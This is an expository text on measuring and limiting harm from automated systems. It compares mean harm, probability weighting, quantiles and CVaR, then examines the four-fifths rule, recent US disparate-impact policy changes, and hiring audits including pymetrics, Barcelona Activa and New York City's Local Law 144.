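Once an institution has agreed on what counts as harm to one person and put a number on each person's loss, it still has to combine thousands of losses into a single figure that it can compare with a limit. Institutions usually use the mean, or expected harm.

### The case for the mean

Mean harm multiplied by the number of people gives the total harm. If a hospital uses two tools on the same patients, the mean harm from both together is the sum of the two means, whether or not the same patients are harmed by both. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) notes that other risk measures are not additive in this way. The mean is also easy to estimate, because the average of a random sample is unbiased whatever the distribution of losses.

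The theoretical argument for using expected harm comes from expected utility theory. If someone's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The economist John Harsanyi extended this to society by imagining an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anybody. This observer would choose the arrangement with the lowest average loss of utility.

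Suppose two systems each affect 1,000 people. The *even* system causes each person 1 unit of harm, while the *concentrated* system causes ten people 100 units each and everyone else none. Both cause 1,000 units of harm in total, a mean of 1 unit per person.

A follower of Harsanyi would see no difference. On a true utility scale, a person is indifferent between a certain loss of 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, so anyone who still thinks the concentrated system is worse may have scored the severe loss too low. This is a strong reply if the numbers are utilities. In practice they are more often days in hospital, sums of money or points on a scale, and a hundred days in hospital may well be more than a hundred times as bad as one.

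Even if harm is measured on a perfect scale, the total doesn't depend on who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people out of 100,000. Under one, the victims are all poor African-Americans, and under the other they are picked by chance. Most people would react very differently to the two. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty to the total harm if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5 units and the list includes a neighbourhood of 100 people. The penalty applies if all ten victims of the concentrated system live there, because the neighbourhood's average is then 10, but not if they live in ten different neighbourhoods of that size.

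Somebody has to list the groups in advance. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people, so that no policy could sacrifice a few people unnoticed. But then almost any policy that seriously harms one person would incur the penalty, and when every policy incurs it, they are again compared by total harm. The penalty is also the same whether a group exceeds the margin by a little or a lot.

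### A named victim or a lottery

In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) imagine that one unit of harm must fall on one person in a group of 100. A policymaker could pick Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, or hold a lottery among all 100. Expected harm is 1 unit in every case. Afterwards, one person has lost 1 unit and 99 have lost nothing, so measures of final losses can't distinguish the policies either. To distinguish them, a measure must use each person's chance of harm beforehand.

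*Probability weighting* does this. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the weight is

w(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)<sup>*a*</sup>), with *a* between 0 and 1.

Heidari and colleagues add up the weighted probabilities to get a "perceived" total harm. With *a* set at 0.5, for illustration, the totals are:

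| Who bears the risk | Chance for each | Weighted chance | Perceived total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two people | 50% | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Three people | 33% | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| All 100 | 1% | 0.12 | 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that the coin toss between two people gives the lowest total for every value of *a* below 1. Some real policies look similar. A machine once used for lethal injections had two switches, thrown by two people, and a computer that randomly chose which switch worked and then erased the record. The American military draft once left men uncertain from age 18 to 26. The government replaced that arrangement with priority groups by age, which concentrated the risk on fewer men at a time. Heidari and colleagues offer these cases as suggestive evidence about how people react, and do not recommend choosing policies this way.

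Beckers and colleagues include weights in their measure of harm and let them vary. In one of their examples, a driverless car has a fatal accident on one trip in a million at the speed limit, and on one in two million at 80% of the limit. They score a death at −1,000,000, a prompt arrival at 1 and a late one at 0.9. Average utility is then about 0 for the faster car and 0.4 for the slower one, yet most people would buy the faster car. Beckers and colleagues explain this by assuming that people treat such small risks as zero. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, many Americans exaggerated the danger of flying and drove instead, and more people died as a result.

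If weights can either shrink a small risk to nothing or inflate it, depending on how familiar the risk is, they can explain almost any reaction after the event. They are much less useful for setting a standard beforehand. The faster cars would kill about 500 more people over a billion trips, whatever weight their buyers put on the risk.

Relying on the inflated weights can lead to equally bad decisions. Heidari and colleagues describe a company that could bury toxic waste beside a house, where it would kill the three residents, or vent it over a city of three million, giving each person a one-in-a-million chance of death. Either option causes three expected deaths. With *a* at 0.5, the perceived total is 3 for the house and about 73,000 for the city, so a regulator who relied on it would tell the company to bury the waste.

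Wording can also change which option seems better. Suppose a clinic has 99 places for 100 patients, and can either leave Bob out or let Bob and Chloe toss a coin for the last place. If a missed place counts as a harm, the coin toss is better, because its perceived harm is 0.87, compared with 1 for leaving Bob out. If a place counts as a benefit, leaving Bob out is better, because its perceived benefit is 99, compared with 98.87 for the coin toss. The way a risk is described also affects the result of Beckers and colleagues' formula, which weights each possible situation separately. Splitting a 2% risk into two 1% causes raises its weight from 0.14 to 0.23, although the patient's danger is the same.

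Probability weighting may help a hospital predict how patients will feel about a lottery, but it is a poor basis for setting a limit on harm.

### Quantiles, tails, groups and inequality

The main alternatives to the mean are calculated directly from the distribution of losses. In these formulas, *L* is the loss of a randomly chosen person, *m* is the mean loss, E again denotes an average, and α is a level such as 99%.

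- The *quantile* is the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ α. Banks call it value at risk.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average of the worst 1 − α share of losses. It equals the minimum, over all *x*, of *x* + E[max(0, *L* − *x*)] ÷ (1 − α).
- The *worst group's mean* is the largest value of E[*L* | group *g*] over all the groups *g*.
- An *inequality index* measures how unevenly losses fall. One common index is ½ × (E[(*L* ÷ *m*)²] − 1).

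| Measure | Even system | Concentrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 0 |
| 99% CVaR | 1 | 100 |
| Worst mean among ten groups of 100, all victims in one group | 1 | 10 |
| Worst mean among ten groups of 100, one victim in each | 1 | 1 |
| Inequality index | 0 | 49.5 |

The concentrated system is the safer of the two as measured by the quantile, because exactly 99% of people lose nothing. This would be true even if each of the ten victims lost a million units. An eleventh victim would raise the quantile from 0 to 100.

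CVaR averages the losses of the ten worst-affected people, which gives 100. At the 95% level it would average the worst 50, including 40 who lost nothing, and give 20. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that a common shortcut, averaging all losses at or above the quantile, can give the wrong result when many people have the same loss. In the concentrated system the 95% quantile is 0 and everyone's loss is at least 0, so the shortcut averages over everybody and gives 1. The formula above avoids this error and changes smoothly with α, while the quantile can jump.

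The worst group's mean detects the concentrated harm only if the victims share a group that the auditor has listed. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) considers every possible group instead. It multiplies the gap between each group's mean and the overall mean by a weight for the group's importance, then takes the largest result. The ten victims have a gap of 99, but how serious the problem looks depends largely on the choice of weight. The result is 0.99 if the weight is their share of the population and 9.9 if it is the square root of that share.

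The inequality index has a different fault. It would still be 0 if the even system did 1,000 units of harm to everybody. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) proposes measures of social welfare from economics, which account for people's overall welfare as well as risk.

### Coherence

In finance, a risk measure is *coherent* if it meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if some losses rise and none fall, the measure does not fall.
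- Subadditivity: the risk of two things together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every loss doubles the measure.
- Translation invariance: adding 1 to every loss adds 1 to the measure.

The mean, CVaR and the worst group's mean meet all four conditions. The inequality index fails every condition except subadditivity. For example, raising everyone's loss to 100 in the concentrated system would reduce the index to 0.

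The quantile fails subadditivity. Suppose a hospital uses two tools, and each independently has a 0.8% chance of causing a patient 100 units of harm. The 99% quantile is 0 for each tool. But a patient has about a 1.6% chance of harm from at least one of them, so the quantile for both together is 100. A supplier could reduce the measured risk to zero by dividing one product into two and having each assessed separately. This would not work with CVaR, which is 80 for each tool and about 101 for both together, less than the sum of 160. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* makes the same point about the quantile with a portfolio of two bonds.

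Acerbi and Tasche write in *Expected Shortfall* that speaking of non-coherent risk measures is "as useless and dangerous as speaking of non-coherent measures of temperature". Their case is strongest for a bank, which owns all its bonds and can offset a loss on one with a gain on another. One patient's recovery does not compensate another patient for a stroke, so subadditivity between people needs a separate justification.

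A coherent measure can also penalise a fair procedure if an institution applies it to each person's own prospects and adds the results. Suppose either Bob or Chloe has to lose 100 units. If an official picks Bob, his 99% CVaR is 100 and Chloe's is 0, so the total is 100. If the official tosses a coin instead, each has a 50% chance of losing 100, so each has a CVaR of 100 and the total is 200. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) calls this increase the "fairness premium", because both people face the same prospects before the toss. If the mean replaces CVaR, the premium is always zero. Compensation can remove the premium in this example. If whoever escapes the loss pays the other person 50, both lose 50 however the coin lands, and the total returns to 100. Compensation works much less well when the loss is a missed diagnosis rather than money.

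### Fairness as a risk measure

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, apply this theory to groups. They calculate the average loss in each group, then summarise the group averages with a risk measure instead of the ordinary mean. The measure must satisfy seven conditions. Five amount to coherence plus a technical requirement about limits. The sixth, *aversity*, requires the measure to exceed the mean whenever the group averages differ, which rules out the mean itself. The seventh requires the measure to depend only on the sizes of the losses and the groups' shares, not on which group bears which loss.

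Their justification for subadditivity is that otherwise a designer could lower the measured risk simply by dividing people into finer groups.

Monotonicity matters just as much, because a measure without it can reward making people worse off. Suppose a designer uses the mean of the group averages plus twice their standard deviation. Two equal groups with average losses of 0 and 2 score 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. If the first group's loss rises to 2, the score falls to 2, although nobody has gained. (Williamson and Menon attribute the failure of this kind of measure to the convexity condition, but it is monotonicity that fails.)

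Their main example is CVaR across groups, where α sets how much attention goes to the worst-off. With α near 0 it is the average over groups, which is Harsanyi's principle if every group has equal weight. With α near 1 it is the worst group's mean, the focus of the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle. (Their formula for *n* equal groups averages the worst *n*α of them, which should be *n*(1 − α).)

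In the running example, the tool misses 10% of the people in need in group A and 20% in group B, which has a fifth of the people in need. For α up to 0.8, the CVaR in percentage points is

10 + 2 ÷ (1 − α).

The CVaR is 12% when α is 0, which equals the overall miss rate and is within the health system's limit of 15%. It rises to 14% when α is 0.5 and 20% when α is 0.8, and it exceeds the limit at any α above 0.6. A limit on the CVaR also protects small groups better than a limit on the mean does. In the earlier case, the tool missed everyone in a group that made up a twentieth of the people in need. The overall miss rate stayed within the limit, but the CVaR at an α of 0.8 would be 32.5%.

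Williamson and Menon trained models on artificial data and on a census dataset with men and women as the two groups. Raising α narrowed the gap between groups in how often the model identified positive cases, but lowered accuracy somewhat. The seventh condition is more debatable, because a measure that ignores which group bears a loss treats an extra burden on a group that has historically faced discrimination the same as one on any other group. Williamson and Menon allow a designer to give some groups more weight, but the designer then has to justify the weights.

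An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group can treat each person as a separate group. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) explains that CVaR is then the highest average loss in any subgroup of a given size. If the 99% CVaR is within a limit, so is the average loss of every group that makes up at least 1% of the population, including groups nobody thought to list. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) equivalently describes CVaR as the highest average loss possible when a subgroup's weight can be multiplied by up to 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 100 at the 99% level.

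This protection helps little when every loss is either 0 or 1. The hospital's tool misses 12% of the people in need, so the worst 1% are all people it missed, and the CVaR is 1. It would still be 1 if the tool missed only 2%. CVaR applied to individuals is informative only if the losses reflect severity, so that a missed heart failure counts as a larger loss than a missed telephone call.

### How much data the tail needs

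An auditor with 500 observations has only five in the worst 1% from which to estimate the 99% CVaR. Suppose the auditor samples 500 people from a large population in which 1% lose 100 units and the rest lose nothing. The true 99% CVaR is 100. In about 12% of such samples, two or fewer people lost anything, so the estimate is 40 or less.

The estimate of the mean is imprecise here, with a standard error in the same sample of 0.44, nearly half the true value of 1. Rare severe harm makes every summary hard to estimate, but an error in the records usually distorts CVaR more than the others. In 500 records from the even system, a typing error that turned one loss of 1 into 1,000 would raise the estimated mean by 2 and the estimated CVaR by 200. The 99% quantile would not change. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) reports that statisticians disagree about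 whether this makes the quantile preferable. When measuring harm to people, ignoring extreme records can be a disadvantage, because some of them are correct.

Finding no harm is also weak evidence that a system is safe. If the true rate of some harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*, so after 500 patients without a death, the death rate could still be 0.6%. If a death counts as a loss of 1,000 units, expected harm could be as high as 6 units, six times that of the even system.

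*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a test for AI agents before companies deploy them, takes some of this into account. A system passes only if an upper confidence bound on its CVaR is within the tolerance. The tester has to fix the loss function, tail level, tolerance and confidence level before looking at the results, so that a company can't try several tail levels and report the most flattering. However, the suggested bound comes from the bootstrap, which redraws samples from the test's own records. If a harm occurs once in 1,000 cases, a test of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, and then no redrawn sample will contain any either. *READY or Not* acknowledges that its estimates are weak when few observations fall in the tail. A company could add the 3 ÷ *n* calculation for severe harms it has not yet seen.

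### Scoring forecasts of harm

A regulator can compare suppliers' forecasts of the mean harm their tools will do by averaging (forecast − actual loss)² over patients. The true mean has the lowest expected score, so a supplier gains nothing by misstating its forecast. Quantiles also have a scoring rule with this property, but CVaR does not.

Suppose every patient in one clinic loses 1 unit, while in another clinic of the same size a quarter of patients lose 2 and the rest lose nothing. The average loss among the worst-off half is 1 in both clinics. If a scoring rule rewarded correct forecasts of this average, a forecast of 1 would have the best expected score in each clinic. It would then also have the best expected score for all the patients together, because that score is the average of the two clinics' scores. But the average loss among the worst-off half of all the patients is 1.25, so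 no such scoring rule can exist.

Fissler and Ziegel prove that a single rule can score CVaR and the quantile together, provided the quantile is unique. Once the quantile *v* is known, CVaR is the mean of *v* + max(0, *L* − *v*) ÷ (1 − α), so squared error can score it. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes the practical drawback that a regulator can compare only suppliers that report both numbers.

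The *expectile* is both coherent, at levels of at least 50%, and possible to score on its own. At the 99% level it is the number *e* for which

0.99 × E[max(0, *L* − *e*)] = 0.01 × E[max(0, *e* − *L*)].

It is 1 for the even system and 50 for the concentrated one. A hospital would find it much harder to explain to patients than the average of the worst 1%. An auditor who only estimates CVaR from past outcomes doesn't need a scoring rule.

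### Certifying a limit on the tail

An auditor can put an upper bound on a quantile without knowing the shape of the distribution of losses. The chance that 299 randomly chosen people all have losses below the 99% quantile is at most 0.99<sup>299</sup>, just under 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the quantile is no higher than the largest of those 299 losses. With 500 people, the auditor can use the second-largest loss as the bound with at least the same confidence.

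No such bound is possible for CVaR, or even the mean, unless the losses have a known maximum. A harm too rare to appear in the sample could still be severe enough to raise the average to any level. Whoever sets the maximum severity therefore influences what the auditor can certify.

*Quantile Risk Control* uses a sample to bound the whole distribution of losses, and from this derives bounds on quantiles and CVaR. A designer can calculate the bound for several versions of a system and choose one whose bound is within the acceptable limit. In one experiment, where a model ranked applicants to a nursery school, the method bounded CVaR separately for families in good and poor financial circumstances. Its best version achieved a lower CVaR in both groups than the other methods tested. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) finds that the earlier approach tends to overestimate risk, and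 offers tighter bounds that still hold for finite samples. A hospital with few records would benefit most, because an unnecessarily high bound could lead it to reject a safe tool.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly and can do so during training. Its guarantee requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the designer adjusts the system. Misses meet this condition because lowering the cut-off never causes the tool to miss more people. A loss that also counted needless treatment would not, because lowering the cut-off would reduce one harm and increase the other. The guarantee also requires that the order of the data carry no information, so it may fail if next year's patients differ from this year's. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) removes that requirement by adjusting the system as outcomes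 arrive, and tests the method on toxic output from language models. But for a rare medical harm, a hospital might wait a long time for the outcomes that would trigger an adjustment.

### Who sets the severity scale

The concentrated system has the same mean as the even system only because somebody scored the severe loss at 100. If the score were 50, its mean would be 0.5 and it would look better than the even system. If the score were 200, its mean would be 2 and it would look worse. The 99% CVaR would also change, to 50 or 200, but it ranks the concentrated system as worse whenever the severe loss exceeds 1. People who agree that one harm is worse than another, but not by how much, may therefore find it easier to agree on the CVaR ranking.

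Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, distinguishes between experts who calculate risk and a wider group of people who deliberate about it. He favours deliberation, because AI systems and their uses keep changing and precise figures can give a false sense of certainty. The choice also affects whose evidence counts. Hospital staff might score a needless home visit at 1, while patients who had received one might score it much higher. Budish accepts that deliberation is slower and less predictable. A regulator would also still need numbers to enforce a limit. Deliberation seems best suited to setting the scale, with the people the tool affects taking part, before anyone calculates the results.

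The scale also has to fit the use. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) calls for any summary figure to give more weight to whatever matters most in the setting, and to show how each component contributed. A hospital could show the contributions by publishing the number of people at each level of severity beside the total. Anyone who disagreed with the scale could then recalculate the total.

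### When rare cases decide everything

CVaR doesn't count harm to anyone outside the tail. A third system might cause 99 units of harm to each of ten people and 90 units to each of the other 990. Its 99% CVaR is 99, so it ranks ahead of the concentrated system, which has a CVaR of 100. Yet its total harm is about 90,000 units instead of 1,000. An institution that minimised CVaR alone would impose 90 units of harm on each of 990 people to spare ten people 1 unit each.

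Piorkowski and colleagues also want a risk metric to reflect every improvement in the risk it covers. A 99% CVaR does not change when risk falls for the 99% of people outside the tail, so it gives a supplier no reason to reduce their risk. The worst group's mean has the same weakness, and in a small group it may depend on a few unlucky cases.

An institution can avoid the extreme result by combining the two measures:

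(1 − *k*) × mean + *k* × CVaR, with *k* between 0 and 1.

This combination is coherent, and it ranks the concentrated system ahead of the third one as long as the mean has a weight of at least about 1.1%. But choosing *k* still means deciding how much extra harm to everyone else is acceptable in order to spare the worst-off. With *k* at 0.3, the concentrated system scores 30.7. A system that caused all 1,000 people 30 units of harm each would score 30 and rank ahead of it, despite causing thirty times the total harm. With *k* at 0.01, the concentrated system scores 1.99 and would rank ahead of any system that caused everyone 2 units of harm.

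## Limits set on an average

Someone must set a limit before an institution can use any summary to pass or fail a system. Most limits in use apply to an average or to a comparison of two averages. The limit that auditors of algorithms know best dates from 1978 and concerns hiring.

### The four-fifths rule

Under US guidelines for employers, a group's *impact ratio* is

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

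A ratio of selection rates below 0.8, or four-fifths, generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*. If an employer interviews 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. A selection rate is an average in which each selected applicant counts as 1 and each rejected applicant as 0, so the rule limits a ratio of averages.

Four federal agencies adopted the rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They were applying *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. Showing a low ratio is only the first step in a disparate-impact claim, and the employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity.

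Under the guidelines, a ratio above four-fifths may still count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below four-fifths may not if it rests on small numbers. Auditors often simplify this by reporting adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* is at least 1.96 on the two-sample test. This version is lenient towards small employers. If one recommends 18 of 30 White applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67 but *z* is only 1.5, so the auditor reports no adverse impact.

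The verdict also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the running example, the hospital's tool finds 90% of the people in need in group A and 80% in group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.89, which is above four-fifths, but the tool misses people in need twice as often in group B. When most people get the favourable decision, the ratio of success rates can be close to 1 even if one group's failure rate is several times the other's.

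### The federal retreat

The rule's legal position is now unsettled. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order aims to end disparate-impact liability wherever possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, then decided to stop disparate-impact investigations. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

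On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful because they push employers to take race into account. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself discrimination.

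This is a serious objection to any limit on group outcomes, because an employer can meet the limit by adjusting the results without improving the procedure. It is less persuasive against an employer who uses the ratio to discover that a test is useless and then drops it for everyone. But the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, a vendor that retrains a model to raise its impact ratio might be breaking the law.

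The opinion would also make claims much harder to win. Employers would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while workers would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity. Employers would be liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. A biased label like the one in the hospital-spending case would probably not create liability, because nobody chose it in order to disadvantage anyone.

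The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring point out, and disparate impact has been part of the statute since 1991, so workers can still sue. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the federal personnel office (OPM) removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations effective 31 July, with little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in the coming year, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It later sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the same ones, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

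Employers must still keep the records needed to calculate the ratio. Fifteen days after the opinion, federal officials extended the guidelines' record-keeping requirement to June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). On 8 December 2026, however, the EEOC voted to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on the race and sex of their workers, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Investigators used those figures to decide which employers to examine, although the figures cannot be used to calculate an impact ratio because they do not include applicants.

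### One vendor, 1,746 positions

Even where the rule applies, someone has to decide which applicants to average over. Suppose a vendor supplies the hiring software for two jobs.

| | White applicants | Selected | Black applicants | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 500 | 80% | 800 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Office job | 500 | 40% | 200 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 54% | 0.90 |

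Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, but the pooled figures pass, because more Black applicants applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. If each job selected both races at the same rate, 40% for the office job and 80% for the other, but 900 of the 1,000 Black applicants applied for the office job, the pooled ratio would be 0.73.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the first kind of error in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish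 at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and employers typically rejected the rest without further consideration.

Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then applied both conditions described above separately to each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

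| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

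The correction uses the Benjamini-Hochberg method with a false discovery rate of 5%. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. Grouping positions by occupation hid almost all of these disparities. Only architecture and engineering still had average ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

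The 82 positions with adverse impact after correction made up only a tenth of the positions tested but received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. They averaged 488 applications each from Black applicants, compared with about 200 at most across all tested positions. Their large share of applications is partly due to the test, because a disparity is easier to confirm where there are more applicants. Some smaller positions with equally low ratios probably went uncounted.

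Bommasani and colleagues also give an average impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants and 0.962 for White applicants. The 0.839 is easy to confuse with the pooled 0.90, but it is an average over positions, with each position's ratio calculated against whichever group did best there. Chance affects which group does best, so the average tends to fall below 1 even without real disparities.

About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, although few positions had adverse impact against women overall.

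Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, and the researchers had no names to infer it from. They expect their results to understate the problem, because they could not count affected people who did not state their race or test positions where too few did. That is right for the total number of people affected, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who do not. Many applicants also lived outside the United States (the most common city was London), so for them the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark.

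The researchers did not know whether the games predicted job performance, whom the employers hired, or whether a less discriminatory model was available. The disparities they found would therefore justify an investigation, but do not show that any employer broke the law. The results also come from one vendor with an unusual product, so they may not apply to software that reads CVs.

### The same person rejected everywhere

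A separate average for each position would still not show how often the same people are rejected by every employer, an effect Bommasani and colleagues studied. Suppose two employers each reject 42% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 18% of people who apply to both are rejected by both. If both employers use the same model, 42% are. The selection rates and impact ratios are the same in both cases.

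In the data, 42 models served more than one company. Most repeat applicants were assessed by different models, but their game results were reused for up to 330 days. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Among the 522 who applied for ten, 4% (about 21 people) received none. Both shares were higher than they would have been if the decisions were independent.

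Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But if applicants chose among the kinds of positions that similar people had applied for, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 83,000 invented applications were sent to 108 large American companies, to show that this pattern is peculiar to a shared vendor. The rejections were consistent with the companies deciding independently. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters had designed the applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so several employers may reject the same person for good reason even if they share no software. A better comparison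 would follow real applicants who apply to employers that use different vendors.

### Parity at the end of the process

Pooling can also hide a disparity within a single organisation. Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, matches job seekers with vacancies. An analyst turns an employer's requirements into search terms, looks for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and draws up a shortlist from which the employer chooses. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022. Eticas, which also examined the Latin American child-welfare model, carried out the audit.

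Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's, well above the four-fifths threshold. Shortlisting rates for different kinds of vacancy were less even.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
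| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did worst in full-time and better-paid jobs. A hiring rate would not show this even if every figure were correct, because a low-paid part-time job counts the same as a high-paid full-time one. The agency also matched women with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 a year lower than for men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors.

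A selection rate also covers only people who enter the process. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Either way, the group has no selection rate to compare, so a rule based on impact ratios would not detect the most complete exclusion in the audit.

The evidence for parity at the final stage is weak because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions after it sends them a shortlist, so its hiring records may be incomplete. The stage figures also have problems. Men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.89%, is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands, so the bands must leave out many entries. The dataset also has no information on skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the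 full-time gap because analysts do the matching, but analysts may well consider the hours candidates say they want.

Some results for smaller groups need even more caution. Candidates from outside the EU had an impact ratio of 0.63 at shortlisting, and the audit reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. But it also reports that there were 242 people in this group, and one person in 242 is 0.4%, so the percentage, the group size or both must be wrong. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted at less than a third of the rate for men, but there were only 285 of them, of whom about ten were shortlisted.

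The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so it also narrowed in relative terms, though the audit could not establish why.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not defend a racial disparity in test results by pointing to its final promotion figures. In that case, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White ones. The Court reasoned that the law protects each individual, and that the Black candidates who had failed the test gained nothing from the promotion of others.

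### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 applies this kind of ratio to hiring software. Since July 2023, employers in New York City who use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion have needed a bias audit from the past year. They must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might lead to a lawsuit.

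If a tool sorts people into "recommended" and "not recommended", the auditor compares selection rates. Many tools give only a score, so under the city's rules the auditor calculates a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the whole sample's median. A group's impact ratio is then its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The city's first draft, in September 2022, compared average scores. The revised version replaced the average with the median cut-off. To see what was wrong with the draft, suppose that groups A and B have 100 applicants each, that 70 people in A and 30 in B score 76, and that everyone else scores 70.

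| | Average score | Share above the median of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 74.2 | 70% |
| Group B | 71.8 | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 0.97 | 0.43 |

An employer that interviewed the top-scoring half would interview more than twice as many people from A as from B, but the ratio of average scores is nearly 1. A vendor could bring the ratio even closer to 1 by adding 100 points to every score, which would change neither the employer's decisions nor the share of each group that scores above the median.

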